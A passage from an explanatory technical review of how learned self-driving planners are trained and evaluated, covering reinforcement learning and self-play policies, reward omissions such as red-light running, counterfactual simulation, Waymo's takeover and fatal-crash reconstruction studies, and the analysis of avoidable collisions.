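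*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that chooses among 8,192 candidate paths drawn from recorded driving. A network scores each path for collisions, staying on the road, progress and similarity to the human driver's path. A separate filter demotes paths that leave the predicted road area within four seconds or touch a detected object within one second. The filter assumes that objects keep their velocity, and it doubles the size of pedestrians and cyclists as a margin. The researchers trained the planner further with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for departing from the imitated policy's choices.

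This filter is much weaker than Geiger and Straehle's layer. At 30 km/h, a car travels 8.3 metres in one second, slightly less than it needs to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so avoiding anything further away depends on the learned scores. The filter cannot react to a pedestrian whom the cameras miss. If fewer than 256 paths pass, the best of the rejected ones fill the remaining places. Lim and colleagues give no closed-loop scores, so the filter's effect is unknown.

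The third-place entry is much better documented. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but cannot turn at junctions. They trained it first on human recordings and then on its own rollouts, in which a program with access to the map supplied a path back to the route. A hand-written rule limits the car's speed according to the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead. The table covers 433 test scenes.

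| Version | Score (0 to 1) | Left the road or route | Caused a front collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot | 0.38 | 132 | 38 |
| After training on human recordings | 0.77 | 56 | 15 |
| After training on its own rollouts | 0.91 | 16 | 15 |
| The same, without the rule for the vehicle ahead | 0.76 | 19 | 76 |

Training the policy on its own mistakes taught it to steer but not to brake, because the corrections never included slowing down. Front collisions stayed between 12 and 18 in every training variant, and removing one rule increased them fivefold. Even with the rule, the car hit crossing or oncoming traffic when turning left, and training on rollouts did not reduce its collisions in scenes with pedestrians near its path.

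### Rewards in place of demonstrations

Policies such as BC-SAC combine a reward with imitation. *DriveZero*, by Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi (2026), leaves out the imitation and trains a policy called DriveRL from random initial values. The policy receives the positions of other road users, the map and two points to drive towards. Each simulation starts from one of about 920,000 recorded scenes. Other vehicles follow log replay in half of the simulations and the Intelligent Driver Model in the other half, while pedestrians always replay their recorded movements. To add danger, the simulator occasionally makes a car ahead brake at up to 10 m/s². Training covered about 330 years of simulated driving in 21 hours on 96 graphics processors.

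At each step without a crash, the reward is

*r* = *g* + (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₆) / 110

where *g* is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal. The six scores, each between 0 and 1, cover lane crossing, lane position, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. A collision costs 1 point and ends the episode, and leaving the road costs about 2.

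An episode has 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so a perfect drive earns 1.5 points and a car that stays parked with perfect scores earns 1. A car that crashes halfway gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The reward therefore passes the check that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier rewards. But if future points count in full, driving would still earn as much on average as parking if one drive in four ended in such a crash and the rest were perfect. DriveRL crashes far less often than that because it can usually reach the goal without a collision. The exact penalty matters most when safety and progress conflict.

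The table gives scores out of 100 on nuPlan. PDM-Closed is a planner built from hand-written rules, and Flow Planner learned from human driving.

| Planner | Val14, log replay | Val14, reactive | Test14-Hard, log replay | Test14-Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 93.53 | 80.32 | 85.96 | 68.80 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 65.08 | 75.19 |
| Flow Planner | 90.43 | 83.31 | 76.47 | 70.42 |
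| DriveRL | 95.16 | 94.25 | 89.97 | 89.18 |

DriveRL's lead is largest on the hard scenes. Like DriveMLP, it learned in closed loop, though DriveMLP also had a reward for staying close to the human driver. DriveRL's reward resembles the benchmark's scoring formula, which gives it an advantage over planners that learned from people. The replayed human does badly in reactive traffic because a recording cannot respond to cars that now move differently.

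The team then used DriveRL to teach a camera-based planner, DriveZero. On NAVSIM, DriveZero's best version scored 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. The lead came entirely from progress, where the planner scored 92.5 and the human 87.5. The human had perfect scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, while the planner scored 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with reconstructed scenes, the same planner scored only 46.6 out of 100, although this was the best result in the comparison.

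### Learning from copies of itself

DriveRL still trained in recorded scenes. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduced GIGAFLOW, a simulator that uses no human driving data. It places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight artificial maps and gives each a destination. The same network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian and learns from all their experiences at once, which is called self-play.

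Each road user receives a reward for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and moving smoothly. The simulator varies the weights of these rewards between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each road user receives its own weights as an input but not those of the others, so it has to respond to its neighbours without information about their intentions.

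Because dangerous moments are rare, the algorithm also filters its training data. A second network predicts the return from each situation, and the algorithm discards steps where the outcome was close to the prediction, up to 80 per cent of the total. This removes most uneventful driving on straight roads but keeps surprising mistakes and successes. A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, takes less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and costs less than $8,000, or under $5 per million kilometres.

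The resulting policy beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of them. In nuPlan's reactive traffic it scored 93.80, just below DriveRL. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. By the researchers' own analysis, nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor errors, four involved replayed pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and two happened because other vehicles ran red lights. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that five of these were avoidable and the policy's fault. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

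These figures depend heavily on who counts as at fault. About a fifth of the policy's infractions in CARLA involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and didn't react to the car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute these to a limitation of the benchmark, and argue that a policy could prevent them only by adapting to that type of scenario. But human drivers also meet people who run out without looking, and often slow down beforehand where this seems likely.

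GIGAFLOW leaves out cameras and represents their failures only as random noise and missing information. The same network controls its pedestrians and its cars, with similar rewards, so nothing ensures that the pedestrians hesitate, turn back or stare at a phone as often as real people do. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe et al., 2026) addresses perception, but not pedestrian behaviour, by extending self-play to end-to-end driving policies. Their performance rose in proportion to the amount of training.

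### Safe but strange

Agents trained only by self-play need a rule for who goes first at a narrow gap, but any rule works if they all follow it. Humans have their own customs, so a car trained this way could drive carefully by the rules it learned and still cause accidents by surprising human road users.

The benchmark results only partly answer this objection. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy drives realistically compared with human data, even though they trained it without any. But most of the traffic in their nuPlan and Waymax tests follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which does not infer other drivers' intentions, so a car with odd habits loses few points. Hao He and colleagues found that adding self-play to DriveRL raised its average nuPlan score only from 93.01 to 93.11, which they attribute to the benchmark's simple traffic. They still used self-play for the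 version they put on a small fleet of real cars, but they give only a demonstration of that version and no failure rate.

Timing is one visible difference from human driving. *DriveZero* shows scenes where the human hesitates on a clear road and the planner drives on, and treats this as an improvement. It may be, but the driver may have noticed something that the recording doesn't show. In Lao Siji's tests, the car was ahead of the human in 31 of the 35 front collisions for which Gao and colleagues could compare the timing, typically by two seconds. Log replay probably caused some of these collisions.

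DriveRL's comfort score depends heavily on how comfort is measured. It scored almost 99 out of 100 on Val14, where the definition of comfort is close to the one in its reward. On extended comfort, a different measure in the second version of NAVSIM, it scored 18 on the original scenes, compared with 79 for an older imitation planner. Some other planners that learned from people also did badly on extended comfort, so the weakness isn't unique to reinforcement learning. Still, a policy can satisfy one definition of comfort and be uncomfortable for passengers.

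### Red lights and other omissions

Written rewards can also go wrong by leaving something out. Neither DriveRL's reward nor the nuPlan score has a term for red lights. In a separate experiment, Hao He and colleagues measured how often a policy ran a red light in scenes where the human had obeyed it. The rate was 3.88 per cent, even though the policy received the colour of the lights as an input. Adding a penalty cut the rate to 2.03 per cent but lowered all six nuPlan scores by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, so a team that selected policies by score alone would have chosen the one that ran more red lights.

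The AlpaSim challenge has the same gap, since it doesn't penalise running a red light. Lim and colleagues warn that their planner can do so because its training labels don't account for red lights. Gao and colleagues tried making their car stop exactly where and for as long as the human had, but found no measurable benefit. In the challenge, a car that stops on time but pulls away late can be hit from behind by a replayed vehicle.

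The concern about gaming is therefore justified, although these policies found no elaborate trick and only failed to follow a rule that the reward left out. Adding a penalty for breaking the rule helps, but designers first have to notice that it is missing, and about one scene in 50 still ended in a violation with the penalty in place. Policies trained by imitation can learn such rules without anyone listing them.

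### What human recordings are still for

Policies trained without human demonstrations can still depend on human data. DriveRL gets its starting scenes, training goals and much of its traffic from recordings. DriveZero also needs recordings because they pair camera images with the positions of nearby road users, which lets DriveRL compute a path for each image.

Human paths also remain good training examples. A smaller version of the camera-based planner scored 93.92 on NAVSIM when trained on human paths, compared with 93.61 when trained on DriveRL's paths for the same routes. But DriveRL can also produce paths for routes the human did not take, which recordings cannot supply, and adding these raised the score to 94.41.

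Recordings of human driving are less useful once the car has left the human's path. Gao and colleagues found that directly imitating the humans in their training scenes lowered the score by 0.07. They kept only the driver's position within the lane to guide corrections.

Human data can also help policies trained by self-play learn driving conventions they may not discover on their own. Hao He and colleagues cite SPICED, a 2026 method that adds a small amount of human driving data to self-play to steer the policy towards conventions compatible with human driving. A modest set of recordings may be enough because the policy can learn to avoid collisions in simulation and needs the recordings mainly to choose among several safe ways to drive.

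## What a counterfactual test is and what the simulator must supply

Most of the closed-loop results so far come from placing a new policy in a recorded scene and computing what happens next. The outcome depends on both the policy and how the simulator moves other road users once the ego vehicle departs from the recording.

### Three questions about a side street

Suppose a recording shows the ego vehicle approaching a junction at a steady speed while another car waits in a side street. A second later, that car pulls out. An engineer can ask three questions about the scene.

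1. What usually follows? Suppose the waiting car pulls out in 10 per cent of similar recordings, but in only 2 per cent of those where the human driver accelerated. People tend to accelerate when the other driver is clearly going to wait, so their acceleration carries information about that driver.
2. What follows if the ego vehicle accelerates? Here the engineer sets the action, whatever a human would have done. The acceleration no longer says anything about the other driver's plans, and the figure returns to 10 per cent, provided that the other driver does not respond to it.
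3. What would have followed in this episode had the ego vehicle accelerated? The other car did pull out. If its driver had no time to react to the change, it would have pulled out anyway, so the figure is close to 100 per cent.

The last question is a counterfactual, which asks what would have happened in a particular observed episode if one thing had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges the three kinds of question as rungs on a ladder. The information needed to answer a question on a lower rung is generally not enough to answer one on a higher rung.

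A counterfactual test of a driving policy replaces the recorded driver's actions with the policy's own. A simpler, related test erases a pedestrian from a camera image and compares only the policy's plans before and after, so it does not require predicting how other road users would respond.

### Inferring the hidden facts first

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Let *H* be the recording up to the moment of the change and *F* the rest. Let *w* be the facts that determine how the episode unfolds, such as whether the other driver intends to pull out and whether he has looked.

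1. Abduction: use both *H* and *F* to infer *w*.
2. Action: replace the ego vehicle's recorded action with the alternative, *a*′.
3. Prediction: work out the result, *G*(*w*, *a*′), where *G* is the rule that turns the facts and the action into an outcome.

An ordinary prediction skips the first step:

counterfactual = average of *G*(*w*, *a*′) over *w* drawn from *P*(*w* | *H*, *F*)

ordinary prediction = average of *G*(*w*, *a*′) over *w* drawn from *P*(*w* | *H*)

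At the side street, the chance that the other driver intends to pull out is 10 per cent given *H* and 100 per cent given *H* and *F*.

A recording rarely shows everything that determined a driver's behaviour. The driver may have looked and judged the gap large enough, or may not have looked at all. Had the ego vehicle been much closer, a driver who looked would have waited, while one who didn't look would still have pulled out. If the recording fits both explanations equally well, the counterfactual is a 50 per cent chance that the car pulls out, even though the real episode had only one outcome.

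For a counterfactual test, a simulator must preserve the hidden facts of the original episode and supply a rule for how each road user responds to the change. Log replay preserves those facts, but its road users don't respond. Most reactive traffic does respond, but it loses much of what was particular to the episode.

### World models that lose the other car

A driving world model is a neural network that generates future camera images from past images and a planned path. Developers often present such models as counterfactual simulators. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, object that the models receive only the past images (*H*) and the planned path (*a*′). The models therefore generate a future that is plausible for similar scenes but isn't constrained by what happened in the recording.

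The error cannot be measured from real recordings, because they contain only one version of each event. The researchers therefore built 186 test cases in CARLA and ran each one three times. In the first run, another vehicle pulls out of a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead. In the second, the true counterfactual, the ego vehicle accelerates, slows or stops instead, while the other vehicle repeats its movements. The third run keeps the altered ego motion but omits the other vehicle's manoeuvre. All three runs share a history of 1.5 seconds, and the score covers the following second.

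An image-recognition network measures how similar the generated images are to the second and third runs:

recovered fraction = ½ + (similarity to true counterfactual − similarity to event-free run) / 2*d*

where *d* is 1 minus the similarity between those two runs. A score of 1 matches the true counterfactual, 0 matches the run without the event, and 0.5 means that the images are equally similar to both. The table gives the scores for two publicly released models, with and without the researchers' repair.

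| Event | Vista | Vista, repaired | DrivingWorld | DrivingWorld, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pulls out of side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

A second image-recognition network gave overall scores of 0.33 and 0.24 before the repair and 0.65 and 0.64 after it. In the illustrated side-street example, neither unrepaired model generated the emerging car. A policy tested inside such a model could accelerate through the junction and still pass the test, because the car would be missing from the simulation.

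The repair needs no retraining. A depth-estimation network converts each frame of *F* into coloured 3D points. A program then projects these points into the view the camera would have had on the new path. The world model fills in only what the recording does not cover, such as the road behind a bus. Projecting the recorded points alone raised the overall scores to 0.68 and 0.67, so nearly all the gain in recovered events came from using the recording.

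As a check, the researchers projected points from a different episode with a similar event. Vista's recovered fraction fell only from 0.66 to 0.62, although a separate measure of image error more than doubled. A high fraction therefore shows that the right kind of event appears, but the image error is needed to tell whether it belongs to the right episode. CARLA's artificial images also differ from the models' training data, which may have lowered the unrepaired scores. But even a perfect model could not infer from *H* alone that this particular driver was about to pull out.

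The other vehicles in these cases follow a script, so they never respond to the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues defend this for a test of about one second because drivers take roughly that long to react. They note that over a longer period, the repaired video would show a pedestrian still walking when in reality she would have stopped.

### When log replay stops being valid

Log replay applies the same assumption to the whole simulation. Its result is correct until another road user would have noticed the ego vehicle's changed behaviour and reacted.

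Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe a hypothetical case in which replaying recorded traffic gives a misleading result. An automated car begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver can tell that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so he or she takes over and returns to the original speed, and the car behind never has to slow. Engineers then simulate what the automated car would have done without the takeover. It slows down, and the replayed car behind drives into it.

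The missing reaction can decide whether the cars collide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the replayed car is 10 metres behind the first, both are doing 30 km/h, and the first brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². The replayed car keeps its speed and hits the first after about 2.2 seconds. A driver who braked equally hard after a one-second delay would close the gap by 8.3 metres and stop 1.7 metres short. A driver who took more than 1.2 seconds to react would still hit the car.

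Log replay can also hide a danger. If a recorded pedestrian stayed on the kerb because a car was approaching fast, she stays there in the simulation even when the policy under test approaches slowly, though on a real road she might then step out. Real collision rates may therefore be higher than those measured under log replay.

### What reactive traffic changes

In the example above, a simulated vehicle that uses the Intelligent Driver Model would brake. It could not swerve if it had to follow the centre of its lane, as in *Driving is a Game* (2025). Learned agents have more options, and Peng and colleagues found that theirs were more realistic and varied than rule-based ones.

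The study of MGAIL at Waymo shows how much the choice can matter. Bronstein and colleagues selected 4,406 segments in which the car's sensors had fully observed at least eight other road users, a criterion that favours busy streets. They gave each policy a route that the human driver had not taken. In one version of the test, all other road users repeated their recorded movements. In the other, a learned model controlled the eight road users nearest to the car's recorded path. The table gives percentages of segments.

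| Policy | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, reactive traffic | Success, replayed traffic | Success, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 32.29 | 17.22 | 59.07 | 72.38 |
| MGAIL | 15.70 | 9.48 | 77.77 | 83.38 |
| MGAIL and BC | 14.09 | 7.27 | 78.05 | 85.69 |

Reactive traffic roughly halved the combined policy's collisions. Its route failures also fell, from 8.95 to 7.04 per cent, which suggests that some routes had been impossible to follow because the replayed vehicles did not make room. The ranking of the policies did not change, and the cloned policy collided 2.3 times as often as the combined one in replayed traffic and 2.4 times as often in reactive traffic. In this test, log replay showed which policy was better, but it was a poor guide to the level of risk.

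The remaining 7.27 per cent still amounts to a collision every 2.3 minutes of busy driving. The reactive agents may have caused some of these collisions, and Bronstein and colleagues say it is hard to determine fault.

Reactive agents also have a drawback that these figures do not show. They start from recorded positions but then drive as people in general might, so the driver who pulled out of the side street in the recording may wait in the simulation. That is acceptable for an average over thousands of segments, provided that simulated drivers pull out as often as real ones. It is a serious defect when testing whether a policy would have prevented a particular crash.

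### Symphony

The reactive agents in that test came from a version of Symphony. Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) had found that policies trained by cloning or adversarial imitation still collided too often to serve as realistic traffic, so Symphony runs several versions of each simulation at once and repeatedly discards the least humanlike ones.

At the start, a network proposes a route for each learned agent. The simulator then runs 16 copies of the scene in parallel, each with different randomly chosen actions. A discriminator scores the learned agents at every step. Every two seconds, the program deletes the worse half of the copies and duplicates the rest. During training, the program uses four copies instead of 16, and the agents also learn from the results of the search.

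Discarding copies can reduce variety, because the manoeuvres that are easiest to simulate survive most often. All the copies share the same route, which prevents some of this because the discriminator cannot select for one route over another. The table covers 10,000 ten-second test segments in which learned agents control the ego vehicle and one other vehicle. The last column measures how much the mix of turns differs from the human mix, so lower is better.

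| Agents | Segments with a collision (%) | Difference in mix of turns (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | 0.99 | – |
| BC | 16.65 | 2.82 |
| BC with search | 1.84 | 5.28 |
| BC with search and routes | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| MGAIL | 5.34 | 1.88 |
| MGAIL with search | 2.97 | 4.14 |
| MGAIL with search and routes | 2.40 | 2.35 |

The search removed nearly 90 per cent of the cloned agents' collisions. Search alone produced too few right turns, but adding routes corrected this. Simulations were harder when they ran longer or included more learned agents. With eight agents, cloned agents using search and routes collided in 5.18 per cent of segments, compared with 2.37 per cent in the replayed recording.

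The search also gives the learned agents hints about the recorded future. Road users that Symphony does not control replay their recorded movements, so a copy that is about to conflict with one of them scores poorly and the search discards it. Igl and colleagues accept this for simulated traffic, where the whole recording is available, but warn that the hints can mislead once the agents have left their recorded paths. A real car has no such recording, which is why Bronstein and colleagues did not use the search for their ego policy.

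### Testing an imitator among imitators

In Waymo's test, the reactive agents were similar to the ego policy in network, representation of movement and training, so both may make the same mistakes.

Suppose one real driver in 1,000 pulls out of a side street without looking, but only one simulated driver in 10,000 does. A policy that hits every such driver will appear ten times safer at that junction than it is. More simulated driving would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

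Imitation could make agents too considerate in another way. Igl and colleagues point out that real drivers pursue their own goals, whereas their agents are in effect cooperating, because all of them are optimized to satisfy the same discriminator. The search probably strengthens this tendency, because a crash caused by inattention looks unusual and the program is likely to delete the copy that contains it. Crashes in real traffic can't be deleted.

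The bias can also go the other way, since clumsy agents cause collisions that human drivers would have avoided. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests traffic models by making the automated car depart from its recorded path. All the learned models collided with the car far less often than log replay did. However, models trained by imitation collided with it much more often than when it kept to the recording, because its new path took them outside their training data. The CATK model was more realistic than SMART by the usual measures but slightly worse at reacting. A good realism score on ordinary recordings is therefore weak evidence that an agent will respond properly to an unusual policy, as a counterfactual test requires.

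Some comparisons are still useful despite the circularity. In Waymo's test, the combined policy did best among agents that had learned in the same way, but it also had the fewest collisions in replayed traffic, which involves no learned agents. The shared training method therefore cannot fully explain its advantage. There is no such check on the absolute collision rate. Testing the same policy among agents of different origins, such as rule-based vehicles, agents trained by self-play and models fitted to real near misses, would at least show how much the rate depends on the agents.

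### What would have happened without the safety driver

Waymo has used counterfactual simulation to assess its own test driving. Schwall and colleagues cover 6.1 million miles its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained safety driver on board, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel up to September 2020. A safety driver who takes over may prevent a collision, so counting only real collisions would overstate the software's safety. For each takeover, Waymo's engineers therefore simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

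1. They ran the software that had been in the car that day, starting from its recorded position and motion, to find out where it would have driven.
2. They checked whether this path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else. If it did not, they counted no contact.
3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people react in emergencies. The model supplies a response time and a braking or swerving manoeuvre, and Waymo had fitted it to real collisions and near misses.
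4. They checked again for contact and estimated how severe it would have been.

This procedure keeps as much of the episode as possible. Everything before the takeover is real, other road users depart from the recording only to avoid a conflict, and the simulation lasts only seconds. In a companion paper, Waymo (2020) contrasts it with rerunning whole recordings using new software, which is much faster but less credible.

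Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were real contacts that followed a takeover. In simulation, they were somewhat worse without the takeover, so the simulated version was counted. None of the 47 was severe enough to make life-threatening injuries likely. Eight involved airbag deployment, five of them in simulation.

The simulations showed that the cars were exposed to a type of accident that was rare among the real collisions. Of 16 rear-end collisions, 14 were real, and in nearly all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Of 15 collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, 14 were simulated. Safety drivers could apparently prevent most collisions between crossing or turning vehicles but could do little to prevent rear-end collisions.

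The figure of 29 depends on the emergency model, which gives one fixed response to each situation. In the earlier example of two cars 10 metres apart, the cars touch if the driver's delay exceeds 1.2 seconds. If one real driver in five would take longer than that, ten such takeovers should count as two expected contacts. A model with a fixed delay of one second counts none, and one with a delay of 1.3 seconds counts all ten. Schwall and colleagues say that some of their simulated collisions might not have happened and that some takeovers they counted as harmless might have ended in a collision. They suggest assigning probabilities instead, and Waymo also uses models with a range of responses, according to its companion paper.

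Even a small error rate could matter because so many takeovers were cleared. More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies at least 27,000 of them. Wrongly clearing one in 1,000 would hide about as many contacts as the simulations found. The real error rate is probably lower, since most takeovers had nothing to do with safety and are easy to judge. But outsiders cannot check Waymo's emergency models, which are proprietary.

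In one case, a car was coming towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road late at night. The engineers concluded from its movements that the driver was badly impaired or exhausted, so they simulated the car continuing without the driver reacting, and it hit the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 mph. Inferring the driver's condition is Pearl's abduction step, done here by human judgement. An alert driver in the same position would have produced a different result.

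### Replacing the drivers in fatal crashes

Waymo's cars had no crashes of the most serious kind in those 6.1 million miles, so the company also studied crashes between other people. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started from all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police records without being told what the work was for. After excluding cases that lacked records, a suitable vehicle or a usable map, the researchers had 72 crashes. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move led to the crash, in 52 simulations and the responder in 39.

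If the researchers had only swapped the driver, many crashes would have disappeared simply because the car arrived later. A car travelling at a 45 mph limit takes about three seconds longer to cover 200 metres than one travelling at 65 mph, and the other car may have gone by then. The researchers therefore shifted the starting point so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither took evasive action. They also assumed that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the collision, which usually makes the test harder. Shifting the start departs from a strict counterfactual, in which arriving three seconds later would count as avoiding the crash. The simulation instead tests whether the software can handle a conflict like the recorded one.

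| Role of the Waymo software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The four less severe cases all involved someone turning left across the car's path, and the impact speed fell by 19 to 66 per cent. The software avoided all 16 collisions with pedestrians, including ten in which it was the responder.

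The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without giving way, and software that reliably follows the rules will not do these things. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot reveal mistakes that automated cars make and people don't. The responder results are better evidence of skill in an emergency, but 12 of the 32 avoided collisions required hard braking or swerving, and some left little room to spare. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result, but every run used the same reconstruction, so a slightly different speed or position could have turned some avoided collisions into crashes, or the reverse. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, and most of the surrounding traffic was missing because police reports seldom record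 it.

Both Waymo studies tested the company's complete driving system, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about an imitation policy on its own.

The human baseline is unfair too. Every case is a crash, so the human drivers' success rate is zero by construction. In a follow-up, Waymo ran NIEON, a model of human emergency responses, through the responder crashes, except those in which the car was hit from behind. The modelled human starts with the Waymo car's speed and position, so the comparison covers only the reaction to the emergency. It leaves out the benefit of the software's careful driving beforehand, although 20 of the 32 collisions the software avoided as a responder needed no hard braking or swerving.

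## Finding avoidable failures and training on them

A simulator can produce far more collisions than engineers have time to study, and many of them reveal little about the policy. If another car swerves across the centre line half a second before impact, no change to the policy would help. Engineers therefore try to pick out the collisions that a better policy could have prevented, and some then use them as training data.

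### Rewinding from a collision

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, judge each collision by rerunning its last moments. If the car collides at step *n*, the simulator goes back to step

*m* = *n* − ρ/Δ*t* (with the fraction rounded up)

where ρ is the minimum reaction time and Δ*t* is the length of a step. The researchers set ρ to two seconds, based on a study of human drivers. With ten steps a second, the rerun starts 20 steps before the collision. They then change how the ego vehicle drives, and if the new run ends without a failure, the collision was avoidable.

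To make this change, they first keep the planner and search for different settings that would have prevented the collision. If they find none, they replace the planner with a cautious substitute policy. For each possible action, the substitute estimates the chance of a collision if the car takes that action and then drives at random. It picks the action with the lowest chance.

The other vehicles keep their own policies during the rerun, so they can respond to the change. For a real recording, Pearl's method requires inferring the other drivers' intentions, but that step is unnecessary here because the simulation is deterministic and its full state is known.

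### One collision at an intersection

The planner in this study was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model adapted for intersections. It brakes for the nearest vehicle inside a fan-shaped area that reaches 20 metres ahead. The fan narrows to as little as 30 degrees when the other vehicle is moving away.

In one test, the car ahead stopped suddenly at the corner while turning. The ego vehicle braked, then accelerated again and hit it. The fan had shrunk to its minimum angle, so the planner no longer took the stopped car into account. A wider minimum should have prevented the collision. Two seconds left enough time to stop from any speed, because the simulated car had a top speed of only 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s². But a wider fan could also change how the planner drives elsewhere, for instance by making it brake for cars that are not in its way.

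Nishiyama and colleagues ran 15,000 tests in each of two scenes at an intersection without traffic lights. An oncoming car turned right across the ego vehicle's path in one scene (traffic drives on the left in Japan), and a car crossed from the side in the other. The other vehicles used 50 policies trained by reinforcement learning, chosen either to drive alike or to drive as differently from one another as possible.

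| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the substitute | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Right turn | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Varied traffic produced ten times as many collisions in the crossing scene, and about two thirds of them were avoidable. In some of the unavoidable ones, a car left its course and drove straight at the ego vehicle.

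### How much the verdict depends on the test

A successful rerun proves that the collision was avoidable in the simulator. A collision may also have been avoidable even if every rerun failed, because the reruns tested only these particular drivers. In the right-turn scene with varied traffic, changing the settings failed to prevent 78 collisions, but the substitute avoided 63 of them. In the crossing scene, it avoided 53 of the 133 that changing the settings had failed to prevent. Without the substitute, the collisions it avoided would have counted as unavoidable.

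A better driver might reduce the remaining 15 and 80. The search tried only 100 combinations of settings for each collision. The substitute assumes random driving after its first action, so it may reject a manoeuvre that needs several good actions in a row.

Whether a collision counts as avoidable also depends on the length of the rewind. Suppose a car doing 30 km/h hits a stationary van, and its brakes can slow it at 4 m/s², so it needs 8.7 metres to stop. One second before impact it was 8.3 metres away, too close to avoid the collision by braking. Two seconds before impact it was 16.7 metres away and could have stopped easily. With a ten-minute rewind, nearly every collision would be avoidable, because the car could take another street. Nishiyama and colleagues keep the interval short so that the rerun stays close to the original episode.

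A test with a short rewind can also miss an earlier mistake. At 60 km/h, the same car needs 34.7 metres to stop but covers only 33.3 metres in two seconds. A test that allowed only braking would therefore classify the collision as unavoidable, even if the car should have been travelling at 30 km/h.

Finally, the search chooses new settings for each collision separately, after it happens. Each of the 102 crossing collisions in the table's fourth column has a setting that prevents it, but there may be no single setting that prevents them all without causing others. Before adopting a new setting, engineers would have to repeat all the tests with it.

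### Recovering a natural crash rate

The planner collided in 235 of 15,000 crossing tests, or 1.6 per cent. That figure does not estimate how often the planner would collide among human drivers, because the researchers had chosen the other drivers for variety. Any method that makes dangerous situations more common also distorts the crash rate. Importance sampling can correct this if the engineer knows how much more common each situation has become.

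Suppose one driver in 1,000 pulls out of a side street without looking. The policy under test hits half of these drivers and never hits anyone else, so its natural crash rate is 1 in 2,000 encounters. In 10,000 ordinary simulated encounters, an engineer would expect ten careless drivers and five crashes, but could easily get two or eight crashes by chance.

Now suppose the engineer makes half of all simulated drivers careless. The same number of encounters produces about 5,000 careless drivers and 2,500 crashes. Careless drivers are now 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. The total is 2,500/500 = 5 crashes in 10,000 encounters, which is again 1 in 2,000. But the typical random error has fallen from about 45 per cent of the estimate to less than 2 per cent. In general,

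estimated rate = (1/*N*) × sum of *p*₀(*x*) / *q*(*x*) over all runs *x* that end in a crash

where *N* is the number of runs, *p*₀(*x*) is the probability of the situation in natural traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test.

A purely adversarial search steers each scene towards a collision and has no known *q*. It might also find 2,500 crashes, but without *q* nobody could tell whether the situations that led to them arise once in 1,000 encounters or once in a billion.

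The weights also cannot correct for situations that the test leaves out. Suppose the policy also hits one in 10,000 attentive drivers, which raises the natural rate to about 6 crashes in 10,000 encounters. If the engineer makes every simulated driver careless, the estimate is still 5 in 10,000.

### Importance sampling with GAIL traffic

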